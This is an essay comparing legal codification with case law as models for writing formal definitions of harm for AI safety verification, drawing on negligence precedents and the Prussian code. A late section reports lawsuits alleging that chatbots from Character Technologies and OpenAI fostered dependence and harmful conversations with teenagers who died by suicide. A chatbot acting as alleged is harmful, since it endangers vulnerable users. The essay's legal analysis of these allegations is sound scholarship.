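# Case Law and Codes as Models for Formally Specified Standards of Harm

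## The dispute over codification and why formal verification reopens it

Codification means writing the law of a whole field, such as contracts or accidents, into one systematic text that a legislature enacts. The main alternative is common law, or case law, in which courts' decisions in individual disputes guide or bind later courts. France enacted its civil code in 1804, and much of continental Europe and Latin America took it as a model. England has codified parts of its commercial law but has left the law of accidents mostly to judges. Lawyers have argued for more than two hundred years about which method is better. Some computer scientists now face a version of the same choice, because they want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause harm, and such a proof requires first writing down what counts as harm.

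### Negligence, precedent and codes

A shop assistant mops the floor of a grocery and puts out no warning sign. Ten minutes later a customer slips and breaks her wrist. The law of negligence entitles her to compensation if she can show four things. First, the shop owed her a duty of care, as shops do to the people they invite in. Second, the shop breached that duty, because its staff took less care than the law requires. The required level, called the standard of care, is classically the care a reasonable person would have taken in their place. Third, the breach caused the fall, because she would have walked round the wet patch if there had been a sign. Fourth, she suffered damage, here the broken wrist, without which the shop would owe her nothing, however careless the assistant had been.

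Breach is usually the hard part, since "reasonable" does not specify how many minutes a spill may stay on the floor. Suppose the court finds for the customer. Its decision is now a precedent, a decided case that constrains how courts decide later ones. The following week, someone slips in another shop on juice that a child spilled thirty seconds earlier. The shop's lawyer will argue that the earlier decision does not govern, because there the staff had made the puddle and here nobody knew about it. A judge who accepts this argument distinguishes the precedent, which means she declines to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. The precedent remains good law for puddles that staff make. A higher court can go further and overrule the precedent, declaring that it is no longer law. Either way, the judgment slightly changes what "reasonable care" means in a shop without any action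 by a legislature.

A legislature codifying this area of law could write "shops must take reasonable care for the safety of customers" or "shops must mark a wet floor within two minutes". The second is a rule, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts. The first is a standard, which leaves much of its content to whoever judges the act afterwards. In economists' comparisons, a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply. A code can contain either kind, and courts can lay down either kind by precedent, but people who attack or defend codes are often really attacking or defending rules.

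### The case for a code

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that people learn what judge-made law forbids only after they have broken it. In *Truth versus Ashhurst*, which he wrote in 1792 and published in 1823, he compared judges to a man who trains his dog by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. If no court had ever considered a wet shop floor, the grocer would learn that ten minutes without a sign was too long only when a court ordered payment.

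This argument from notice is strongest for the first defendant of each kind, since the second grocer has the first grocer's case to go by. It also supports codes less than Bentham suggested, because a code that told shops to take "reasonable care" would give the grocer no more warning than a law report that used the same words. Bentham needed a code made of rules, and he wanted one that was nearly complete. Judges would apply and interpret it, but their decisions would not bind anyone in later cases, and a judge who found a gap would send the question back to the legislature. So even the most thoroughgoing codifier planned for the text to change, but he wanted the legislature to make the changes, and to make them before the conduct they governed.

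In Germany the grievance was different. Klippel (1999), in *Legal Reforms*, writes that a lawyer there might have to consult dozens of sources, and different ones for each territory, town or even village. These included Roman law, imperial and princely statutes, medieval law-books and local custom. In the summer of 1814, after Napoleon's defeat, the Heidelberg professor Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut wrote a pamphlet, by his own account in a fortnight at most, calling for a single code. Universität Passau's *Die Historische Rechtsschule* reprints his central demand, that all the German governments together enact one body of private law, criminal law and procedure which no single government could then alter as it pleased.

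Thibaut's two main practical arguments, both set out at length in Stern's 1914 edition of the pamphlet, *Thibaut und Savigny*, concerned uniformity and access. Without uniform law, a merchant who traded across a German border had to ask which territory's law applied, and Thibaut cited an earlier jurist who had counted at least 133 controversies on that question. Access was a problem because Roman law filled the gaps in local law, yet nobody had an authoritative text of it. In one standard edition, the variant readings took up a quarter as much space as the text, and that edition drew on only a small fraction of the known manuscripts. Thibaut concluded that the welfare of German citizens depended on whether libraries in Rome and Paris treated visiting German scholars kindly. He wrote that citizens did not exist for the benefit of jurists, any more than they existed for surgeons to practise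 anatomy on them alive. The Prussian government had made the same point decades earlier. Klippel quotes its draft code of 1749, whose compilers put it into German so that the king's subjects could read it themselves.

Thibaut expected German lawyers to go on improving his code. He wanted its drafters to publish their reasons in full, so that every lawyer in Germany could contribute to the same text, and he argued that only a code of this kind made real development of the law possible. He greatly underestimated the labour, which he put at two to four years. Germany eventually enacted a national civil code in August 1896, almost twenty-three years after the constitutional amendment of December 1873 that authorised it.

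David Dudley Field, a New York lawyer, was the American champion of codes. New York's 1846 constitution called for all of the state's law to be put into written, systematic form. Field drafted a code of civil procedure, which New York adopted in 1848, and later drafted a civil code covering private law in general, including negligence. He argued that people who must obey the law must be able to know it, and that the obvious way to make it known is to write it down and publish it. He also argued that making law is the job of an elected legislature, and that a judge who creates a rule while deciding a lawsuit takes over that job. William Sampson, an Irish exile at the New York bar, had made a similar argument earlier when he defended journeymen shoemakers whom the city prosecuted for combining to raise their wages. He objected that the prosecutors relied on principles of English common law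 and could point to no statute.

### The case against

Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a professor in Berlin, answered Thibaut within months. His pamphlet, which Abraham Hayward translated in 1831 as *Of the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence*, became the founding document of the historical school of law. As Stern summarises it, Savigny held that law, like language, begins in the shared convictions and habits of a people and never stops changing. As a society grows more complicated, trained jurists take over developing the law on the people's behalf. In this view, legislation has the modest role of settling controversies and recording customs. A legislator who tries to write out the whole law at once interrupts a process that he did not start and probably does not understand.

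Savigny's second objection does not depend on any of this, and it has held up better. He asked what a person would have to know to write a good code. Since nobody can list every case, the drafter would have to find the leading principles from which the other answers follow, which Savigny compared to the way two sides of a triangle and the angle between them determine everything else about it. Finding such principles was, he thought, among the hardest tasks in jurisprudence, and the jurists of 1814 could not do it. They also lacked a language precise enough to state the result. A code written in that condition would appear to govern the courts, while they actually decided cases by something outside it. Savigny added that an age with enough legal skill to write a good code has little need of one. It would be writing mainly for less capable descendants, which few generations take the trouble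 to do.

Scholars have long disputed whether Savigny opposed all codes or only a premature one. Stern argues, against what was then the usual reading, that Savigny in effect denied that any age was able to codify its law. But Stern also quotes Savigny telling a critic that under certain conditions a code is beneficial and deserves full approval, which is hard to reconcile with opposition to all codes. Such blanket opposition is wrong in any case, since the German civil code came into force in 1900 and worked. The narrower claim, that 1814 was too early, holds up rather well, because the code's drafters could draw on eight decades of the systematic scholarship that Savigny had asked for. His pamphlet did not stop lawmaking in the meantime, as Klippel points out that the individual German states legislated busily and successfully throughout the period.

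James Coolidge Carter spoke for the opposition in New York, where a committee of the city's bar association asked him in 1884 to write against Field's civil code. Like Savigny, Carter held that most private law had never come from a legislature. He traced it to a standard of justice and the usages that standard approves, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016). Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) gives a version of his more original argument, which concerns unforeseen facts. Carter argued that a court must apply a statutory rule to every case its words fairly cover. Because those words are general, they cover many cases the drafters never imagined, and even drafters who choose their words perfectly cannot provide intelligently for such cases.

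If a fire sets off a shop's sprinklers, the rule that shops must mark a wet floor within two minutes would, on a fair reading, require staff to put out signs when they ought to be leading people to the door. Under case law, no one decides how to handle that situation until it happens, and the judge can then ask what would have been sensible.

When Field and his fellow commissioners introduced their draft civil code in 1865, they said that courts would decide unforeseen cases as they always had, by analogy with existing rules or by natural justice. That is a good answer for gaps, the cases that the words of a code do not cover. But Carter's objection is about cases that the words cover by accident, and there the commissioners' answer does not help, because a court that finds an applicable rule has no reason to look for an analogy. Carter's argument, like Bentham's, is mainly about rules, so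 a better reply would have been that legislatures can also write standards. "Reasonable care", for example, covers the sprinklers without producing a bad result.

Carter also thought that a code would change what lawyers argue about. When the common law is in doubt, he wrote, everyone assumes that they should look for the just and sensible rule. Once there is a statute, he wrote, "The dispute is about words." Kinsella (2009), in *Another Problem with Legislation*, quotes the passage at length and with approval. The passage is too generous to the common law, since a judge bound by an awkward precedent may also spend a good deal of time on the wording of old opinions. But it is partly right, and more so as the text becomes more exact.

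Robert Ludlow Fowler replied to Carter on behalf of Field's supporters in *Codification in the State of New York*. He claimed to offer only the usual answers to the usual objections, which suggests that the debate was already familiar. New York never enacted the civil code. The prefatory note to Carter's *Law*, a volume of lectures he had prepared for Harvard, credits his arguments with the code's defeat, though a preface to his own lectures is likely to favor him. California adopted a version of the code in 1872, and its courts went on developing the law around the text.

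The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later gave the underlying difficulty its standard name, open texture. General terms are clear in familiar cases but can leave an unforeseen case undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether a child's electric toy car is one. Hart traced open texture to two human limitations. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring. And because they have not thought of the toy car, they have not decided how much of the park's quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment. Better forecasting would help with the missing facts, but somebody would still have to make the choice. Hart noted that lawmakers can force certainty by fixing a definition and sticking to it, but they then decide future cases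 blindly. His point is close to Carter's, although Hart was not hostile to legislation.

### Who makes the law, and when

Much of this dispute was about who should make the law. Field's appeal to the elected legislature, Sampson's complaint about English doctrine, and the half of Savigny's case that puts a people's practice above a legislator's will all concern that question. So does Thibaut's demand for uniformity. He wanted one source of law for Germany in place of many, and a single supreme court with enough authority could have supplied much of that uniformity without a code. His argument about access concerns whether people can find and read the law, whoever made it. An engineer cannot determine from any of these arguments whether to settle a definition of harm before a system acts or leave part of it open.

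The other arguments are about timing, and they would arise even if one wise and legitimate person made all the law. Bentham's argument from notice favours settling the law's content before anyone acts. Carter's unforeseen cases count against settling it early, and so does Hart's point that people often do not know what they want until they face a case and have to choose. Savigny's doubt about the competence of his age implies that it is a mistake to write the definition before understanding the subject. These arguments apply almost unchanged to a definition of harm in a mathematical language.

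### What a verifier needs

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most general programme for proofs of this kind. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, because testing can miss serious failures however long it goes on. Such a guarantee involves the system itself, a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program or procedure that takes all three and, if it succeeds, returns a certificate, which is a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under that model.

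Let H be the set of all histories, or complete courses of events, that the system could produce in the model, and let A be the set of histories that the specification allows. The verifier tries to prove that every member of H is also a member of A, or H ⊆ A. If that is infeasible, it may instead prove an upper bound on the risk, namely that the probability of a history falling outside A is at most some small number ε.

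Suppose the grocery replaces its assistant with a cleaning robot. The model describes how fast tiles dry and how customers move. The specification allows only histories in which no customer steps on a wet patch that lacks a sign. The certificate might establish that, under this model, the chance of such a step is below one in ten million per day.

The proof covers a vast number of situations that have not happened, and it relies on a standard for whether each one is acceptable. A court can decide whether a situation was acceptable after it happens, but a verifier needs the standard, A, before it starts, because A is part of the statement it is trying to prove. Drafters of legal codes could write "reasonable care" and leave the rest to judges, but in a formal specification the phrase has no meaning until somebody replaces it with a formula.

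Dalrymple and colleagues allow for doubt about the formula. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, which a system might learn from data. This is a sensible hedge against choosing the wrong definition, but it does not postpone the choice, because the distribution is itself a mathematical object that the verifier needs before the proof can begin.

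Carter's objection therefore applies more strongly to a specification than it did to Field's code. When a word like "vehicle" leaves a case undecided, a judge can think about it, but a properly defined set A already includes or excludes every history that the model can represent, even those no one considered. Carter feared that courts would consider only the text of a code, and a verifier is limited to the specification in the same way. The certificate also establishes nothing about events that the model cannot represent. Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit such omissions by requiring the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. They also say that people should assume conditions will shift after deployment, since the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

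Formal verification also revives Savigny's question about competence. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that formal definitions of harm and causation could turn "never cause harm to a human" into a precise specification. They concede that neither term is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. Whether those proposals have identified the principles from which the rest can be deduced is much the same question that Savigny put to the jurists of 1814. The question of who decides also remains. Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification of a guaranteed safe system to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, but whether a proof succeeds does not depend on who chose the specification.

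Suppose the cleaning robot has its certificate, and a year later a court holds a shop liable to a customer who tripped over one of its warning signs. The certificate still proves that customers are very unlikely to step on unmarked wet patches. But it is no longer evidence that the robot meets the standard of care, because the standard now includes something that A left out.

A definition fixed for the sake of a proof need not be permanent. Engineers can replace A with a new set and try to prove the new statement, just as Bentham's legislature could amend his code and Thibaut's lawyers could improve theirs. But from the day the court changes the standard until a new proof succeeds, if one does, the robot is either idle or working under a guarantee about the old definition of harm. How serious this is depends on how often and in which direction standards of care change, and on how much of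 the old proof engineers can reuse.

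## How courts change a negligence standard case by case

A legislature can amend a code at any time, but a court can change the standard of care only when someone has been hurt and has sued, and it sees only the facts that the two sides present. How often the standard changes, and in which direction, therefore depends partly on which injuries reach court.

### From an injury to a precedent

Suppose the customer who slipped in the grocery brings a claim. If the shop argues that the law would give her nothing even if all her allegations were true, a judge can assume they are true and decide only the legal question. Several of the best-known decisions in this area were made this way, and nobody ever established the facts behind them. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where a judge or jury decides what happened. The loser may appeal, and the appeal court usually publishes its reasons.

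Later courts can use those reasons to follow the decision or to distinguish it, as the judge did with the spilled juice. They can also generalise, by explaining several earlier decisions with a principle that none of them stated and then applying it to a new situation. Overruling is rarer, because judges often have a less drastic option.

Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who later became US attorney general, described how these moves add up in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948). Courts compare cases until they find a phrase that seems to explain the results. For a while the phrase stays fairly stable, and judges decide whether new facts fall under it. Eventually the comparisons stretch it so far that it no longer explains anything, and a court drops it. Levi's main example was the duty of people who make or supply goods that injure someone other than the buyer.

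### The duty of manufacturers

In Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), Wright had contracted with the Postmaster General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and injured its driver, Winterbottom, who had no contract with Wright. An earlier decision, Langridge v. Levy (1837), might have helped him. In that case, a seller had lied to a father about the quality of a gun that later burst in his son's hand. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) notes that the English judges declined to extend Langridge. It involved fraud, and Wright had merely been careless. One judge, Baron Alderson, warned that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, there was no reason not to go fifty. Lawyers took the case to stand for a rule called privity, under which a careless supplier was liable only to the people he had contracted with.

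New York's highest court made an exception ten years later, in Thomas v. Winchester (1852). A medicine dealer had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. The jar passed through the hands of druggists before Mrs Thomas took some and fell seriously ill. The court allowed a claim against the dealer, although she had never dealt with him, because a mislabelled poison is likely to injure whoever ends up with it.

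Over the next sixty years, the same court decided case by case which objects the exception covered. Benjamin Cardozo, one of its judges, surveyed those decisions in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), which concerned a claim about a car. The table follows his survey and ends with his own decision in that case.

| Case | Object | Was the supplier liable to someone other than the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
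| Thomas v. Winchester (1852) | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
| Loop v. Litchfield (1870) | Balance wheel of a circular saw | No |
| Losee v. Clute (1873) | Steam boiler | No |
| Devlin v. Smith (1882) | Painter's scaffold | Yes |
| Torgeson v. Schultz (1908) | Bottle of aerated water | Yes |
| Statler v. Ray (1909) | Restaurant coffee urn | Yes |
| MacPherson v. Buick (1916) | Car with a defective wheel | Yes |

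The court had a reason for each answer. The buyer of the saw wheel knew about the defect and wanted something cheap, and the wheel lasted five years before it broke. The buyer of the boiler had tested it himself. But the contractor who put up the scaffold knew that the painter's workmen would stand on it. By the time of the coffee urn case, the judges were asking whether an object would become dangerous if somebody made it badly, instead of whether it was dangerous in the way that poison is.

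Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer. A wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed, and he was thrown from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, though there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Buick's lawyers argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy. Cardozo replied that, whatever the rule had once been, the court had already extended it beyond such things in the scaffold and urn cases. He held that a manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. Buick knew that someone other than the dealer would use the car, since dealers buy cars to resell them.

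Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He thought the ruling went further than any previous decision of the court, and he pointed out that the wheel company, a reputable firm, had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had proved defective before.

Cardozo did not overrule any earlier case. He confined the inconvenient boiler case to its "special facts" and presented his conclusion as the old principle applied to new things. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar then at Harvard, writes in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that few people would dispute that the court was making law. Levi's account reconciles the two descriptions. Each comparison on the way from poison to scaffold to urn to car is modest, but if a product counts as dangerous whenever careless manufacture would make it dangerous, "dangerous" no longer separates one group of products from another. The law then imposes a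 general duty to take care where injury is foreseeable, and privity, which had been the rule, barely survives as an exception.

Cardozo also decided only the case before him and did not give a complete definition of a manufacturer's duty. He left open whether the wheel's maker also owed MacPherson a duty, and wrote that the court would deal with that question when it arose. He discussed an earlier English attempt to state the duty in general terms, and remarked that "comprehensive definition" usually covers some cases it should not and misses others it should.

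### Expansion and retreat in England

The House of Lords, then the highest court for both England and Scotland, reached a similar result in Donoghue v. Stevenson (1932). May Donoghue said that a friend had bought her a bottle of ginger beer in a café in Paisley, that it contained the remains of a snail, and that it made her ill. By three votes to two, the Lords held that the manufacturer owed her a duty if her story was true. Lord Atkin, who cited Cardozo with approval, gave the broadest reason. He said that people must take reasonable care to avoid conduct that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours, whom he defined as those so closely and directly affected that one ought to have them in mind. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the bottle had contained a snail.

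Courts could read Atkin's principle as a rule about bottled drinks or as a theory of the entire law of negligence, and over the following decades they moved towards the theory. They went furthest in Anns v. Merton, reported in 1978, in which residents of a block of flats complained that the local council had failed to inspect the foundations properly. Lord Wilberforce proposed a two-step test. A court should first ask whether the parties were close enough for the defendant to foresee that carelessness would probably cause damage. If they were, the defendant owed a duty unless a policy consideration ruled it out. Under this test, once damage was foreseeable, it became the defendant's job to explain why there should be no duty.

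The Lords soon reconsidered Anns. In Caparo v. Dickman (1990), a company lost money on shares it had bought in reliance on audited accounts, and the Lords rejected its claim against the auditor. Lord Bridge said that foreseeable damage was not enough to create a duty. The relationship also had to be sufficiently close, and imposing a duty had to be fair, just and reasonable. He preferred courts to extend liability gradually, by analogy with duties they had already recognised. In Murphy v. Brentwood, reported in 1991, seven Law Lords overruled Anns after about thirteen years. A homeowner had sold his house at a loss of £35,000 because its foundations had cracked, and the Lords held that the council, which had approved the design, did not have to compensate him. Canadian courts, which were not bound by Murphy, still use a version of the Anns test.

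For years afterwards, lawyers and lower courts treated Lord Bridge's remarks as a three-part test that every claim had to pass. The UK Supreme Court rejected that reading in Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (2018), without overruling Caparo. Police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, who was 76. Lord Reed said that when a careless act physically injures someone, judges need not ask again whether it is fair to impose a duty, because earlier decisions have settled that. He said that when a claim is of a new kind, they should reason by analogy with earlier decisions and consider whether a duty would be fair.

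Some of these changes were riskier than others for people who had been complying with the law. A council that inspected foundations as carefully as Anns required faced no new liability after Murphy, but a manufacturer that relied on privity in 1915 was exposed to serious liability in 1916.

### How courts judge breach

The product cases determine who is owed care, but not how much. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), the American judge Learned Hand held that taking as much care as others in the same business usually take may not be enough. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast each lost a barge in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs in the area had heard the weather forecast and sheltered behind a breakwater. Few tug companies supplied their crews with receivers at the time, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting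 new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Bentham's complaint about notice has some force here, since the tug owners had done what most of their competitors did.

Fifteen years later Hand suggested a way to make the decision. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the employee who should have been minding it was ashore. It drifted into a tanker and sank. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

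B < P × L.

Suppose the grocery does not check its floors regularly, and the chance of a customer falling and being hurt is 10 per cent a year. The average fall costs the customer $80,000. Hourly checks would cost the grocery $3,000 a year and reduce the chance to 4 per cent. P is the reduction, 6 percentage points, and L is the $80,000 loss, so P × L is $4,800 a year. Because this is more than $3,000, the grocery is negligent if it does not check hourly. Checking every half hour would cost another $3,000 a year and reduce the chance from 4 to 2 per cent. The additional benefit is only 0.02 × $80,000, or $1,600, so the grocery need not check that often.

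The result depends on which precautions the court compares. If the customer's lawyer asks only whether the shop should have checked every half hour rather than not at all, the cost is $6,000 and the benefit is 0.08 × $80,000, or $6,400. The shop then appears negligent for not checking every half hour, even though half of those checks are not worth their cost. The customer normally chooses which omission to complain about, so the shop has to point out the cheaper alternative.

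Hand's formula does not supply the other inputs either. A court must still price pain or a death, and if it valued the average fall at $40,000, even hourly checks would not be worth their cost. It must estimate P as the danger appeared beforehand, although it knows that the accident happened. It must also decide whose inconvenience counts as part of B. In Carroll Towing, Hand put no figures into the formula and relied on ordinary judgements about a crowded harbour, short January days and an employee who had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse.

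### What the process needs

Legislatures can take up any subject, but courts can develop case law of this kind only when disputes reach them, as the Cornell law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski points out in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006). He expects persistent problems to reach the courts eventually, but thinks that short-lived ones may come and go without producing any case law. Even a persistent problem can take a long time to reach them. Sixty-four years passed between the mislabelled poison case and the Buick case, though badly made goods were presumably hurting people throughout.

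Injured people also have to be able to sue, which means knowing that they have been harmed and by whom, and having lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A customer with a broken wrist meets these conditions, but a resident of a smoggy city generally does not. Rachlinski mentions a California court that in 1971 refused to hear a claim on behalf of everyone in Los Angeles affected by air pollution against everyone who contributed to it. Legislatures dealt with car emissions instead.

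For courts to change a negligence standard case by case, somebody has to publish the reasons for decisions. A bare jury verdict or a confidential settlement may be just to the parties, but it gives the next judge no reasoning to follow or distinguish.

Finally, changing a standard case by case requires people to accept some harm before there is a rule against it. Winterbottom got nothing, and courts developed the manufacturers' duty that would have helped people like him in later cases, after others were injured. This may be tolerable for broken wrists, because the damage is limited and money can partly make up for it. It is a poor way to learn about a hazard that would kill thousands of people the first time it occurred.

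### Whether single cases mislead judges

Schauer argues that having a real dispute in front of them is more likely to mislead judges than to help them make better rules, though defenders of case law usually say it helps. A rule covers many future cases, so a judge who makes one has to estimate what those cases will be like. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is if an example comes easily to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance the week after a hurricane, for instance, will tend to exaggerate the chance of another. A judge who has just heard days of evidence about one accident may likewise overestimate how common such accidents are. She also has to decide who wins the case, and Schauer thinks this pressure draws her towards whatever rule gives the right result for the parties.

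One of his examples is Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide when judges should admit expert testimony. The expert in that case blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a tyre that its owner had driven until it was bald and had repaired badly several times. The Court produced a rule well suited to excluding bogus experts, but it had no serious data on how many experts are bogus.

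Schauer thinks the problem does not necessarily go away with time. If a rule gives the right result 99 times in 100 and only the hundredth case gets litigated, judges will think the rule works much worse than it does and will tinker with it. Precedent also protects the mistakes they have already made. Both can happen, though a court that changes good rules too readily has at least shown that it can change bad ones.

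Rachlinski also cites several experiments. In one, by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, people set compensation for the family of a pilot who had survived a plane crash but died of cold while walking to safety. They awarded more if he had almost reached a town, though his family's loss was the same. In another, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked whether someone should be liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Participants who had read good things about the defendant's character were more inclined to find in his favour, and they changed their minds about the analogy to support the result they wanted. Cass Sunstein and colleagues found that people awarded more in punitive damages for an outrageous fraud than for a serious physical injury when they saw only one of the two cases,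 but more for the injury when they saw both together.

The bulletin-board experiment is the most worrying, because judges extended the manufacturer's duty in the same way, by deciding whether a coffee urn is like a jar of poison. But Rachlinski says only that sympathies might affect the rules courts adopt if judges behave as the participants did. Schauer cites studies in which an irrelevant starting figure influenced judges as well as lay people, but these concerned damages and sentences, and none tested whether judges write worse rules. He also lists cases, which he says he offers only to show that the distortion exists. He then concludes that it is frequent, but a few hand-picked cases cannot show that. He admits that his choice of examples may suffer from the bias he describes.

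There is also evidence that concrete situations can help people reason. Rachlinski describes a puzzle with four cards showing E, F, 3 and 8. People must choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Fewer than a quarter correctly choose E and 8. When the same logical problem is about four drinkers in a bar and the legal drinking age, about three quarters see that they must check the beer drinker's age and the sixteen-year-old's glass. Rachlinski uses the puzzle to show that context affects judgement, but it also gives some support to the traditional belief that a real case can reveal what a rule requires.

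Defenders of the courts mostly reply that no judge works alone. Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), finds Schauer's account of the risks very persuasive but suggests that his overall verdict may be too severe, and Rachlinski endorses her point that courts learn over time. He notes that appeal judges are further from the emotion of a trial and that courts in other states can reach a different answer, which lets lawyers compare the two. Legislatures have weaker versions of both safeguards. In the car cases, for example, a federal appeals court denied a claim over a defective Cadillac wheel in 1915, Cardozo considered that decision and disagreed with it, and the federal court reversed itself in 1919. Rachlinski does not think either method of lawmaking is better in general.

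Legislatures are also vulnerable to vivid cases. Schauer mentions Megan's Law, which requires public notification about sex offenders and followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl. Schauer and Zeckhauser later said in *The Trouble with Cases* (2010) that this distortion is almost inevitable when regulation happens through litigation, but is also common when rules are made in advance, because so many rules follow notorious events.

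Schauer's objection therefore seems strongest when a court with no others of equal rank lays down a broad rule in the first case of its kind. It is much weaker against the American law on manufacturers, where judges had considered cases about a saw, a boiler, a scaffold, a bottle and an urn before anyone stated a general duty. Anns supports his objection better than most of his own examples do. In that case, Lord Wilberforce announced a test for all of negligence in a dispute about the foundations of one block of flats, and the House of Lords later had to withdraw it.

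### Suits over chatbots

American courts are at an early stage of the same process with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. Her son had used Character Technologies' app, which lets users talk to artificial characters. Garcia alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it and exposed him to harmful conversations.

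On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including negligence. The defendants had argued that the app was a service and that the claims were about speech. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component also survived. It raises a version of the question Cardozo had left open about the wheel company.

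Like the judges in Winterbottom and Donoghue, Conway assumed the facts alleged and asked whether the law would provide a remedy. She did not decide whether anyone had been careless. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had brought similar claims. The settlements create no precedent, because no judge gave reasons for them and an agreement to pay does not determine what duties the companies owed. Lawyers can still cite Conway's opinion, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind any other court. Donoghue also settled after a ruling on assumed facts, but every lower court had to follow that ruling because it came from the House of Lords.

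Suits against OpenAI raise some of the same questions. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in a California state court over his conversations with ChatGPT, alleging defective design and negligence. In November OpenAI responded by blaming his misuse of the product, and seven more suits against the company followed in California. These complaints are allegations, and filing them does not change the law.

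The chatbot cases are unusually vivid, and a judge's sympathies could easily shape whether she sees an app as more like a car or more like a newspaper, as in the bulletin-board experiment. The cases also leave open the harder question in negligence, whether the defendant took reasonable care. To answer it for Character Technologies, a court would have had to consider particular precautions, such as checking users' ages or interrupting conversations about self-harm, and ask what each would have cost and how much danger it would have removed. The company settled with Garcia before any court had done so.

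## Codes that try to settle everything in advance

A legislature can tell a company what precautions to take before anyone sues. Some eighteenth-century rulers and lawyers hoped to settle in advance almost every question a court might face. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, the main drafter of Prussia's 1794 code, was convinced that rules could govern every circumstance in life, according to Kuhli's *Power and Law in Enlightened Absolutism* (2013).

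Critics call such codes rigid, a word that covers several problems, each of which can occur without the others. A code may be so detailed that it fits only the cases its drafters imagined. It may protect only the interests it lists. It may forbid judges to interpret it, or it may depend on a legislature that rarely amends it.

### The Prussian code

The General Law Code for the Prussian States, which took effect on 1 June 1794, had 19,194 sections, according to Hellwege (2012) in *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten (ALR)*. The French civil code of 1804 had 2,281 articles, according to Lücke (2012) in *The European Natural Law Codes*. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Prussian code also covered criminal, constitutional and feudal law, and Hellwege notes that many of its rules were quite abstract. But parts of it were extremely detailed. One section obliged healthy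 mothers to breastfeed. Another 68 consecutive sections dealt with what counts as an accessory to a piece of property, which matters when someone sells a farm or a house. In those sections, the drafters tried to solve every possible case and leave no room for interpretation.

The criminal part included rules for preventing accidents, some of which appear in German History in Documents and Images' *The General Law Code for the Prussian States*. It banned preparing food in copper vessels without a tin coating, and a coppersmith who sold badly tinned pans lost his stock and paid a fine of ten to twenty taler. Anyone who carelessly burned coal in a closed room, where the smoke could endanger people, faced a fine of three to ten taler or jail, even if nobody was harmed. Courts developing a negligence standard would have had to wait for a poisoning. Yet even a code of this size left someone to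 judge whether a person had been "careless" with coal and how much tin a pan needed.

Frederick II, who ordered the code, did not want judges to resolve ambiguities in the law. In 1779 a miller named Arnold lost a lawsuit against his noble landlord. The king concluded that the judges had cheated Arnold, reversed their decision and put several of them in prison. Kuhli writes that Frederick was wrong about the judgment, and that his successor rehabilitated the judges in 1786. The affair nevertheless revived a programme of law reform that had stalled for decades. Lücke reports that in 1780 Frederick ordered a state commission to resolve ambiguities in legislation. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that rules made in advance often follow notorious events. That seems to fit Prussia well, although there the king had also misunderstood the event.

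The code of 1794 kept the commission and set out when judges had to consult it. Suppose the code had required shopkeepers to mark any wet floor, and a customer slipped on spilled lamp oil. A judge could rely on the words of the provision, read in context, or on its purpose if that was immediate and beyond question. If he still doubted whether oil made a floor wet, he had to write to the law commission, without naming the parties, and base his decision on its answer. The parties could still appeal in the usual way.

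A judge who found no provision at all, however, had to decide the case from the code's general principles and its provisions for similar situations, then report the gap to the head of the judiciary. Judges therefore had more freedom when the code had no provision than when it had an unclear one.

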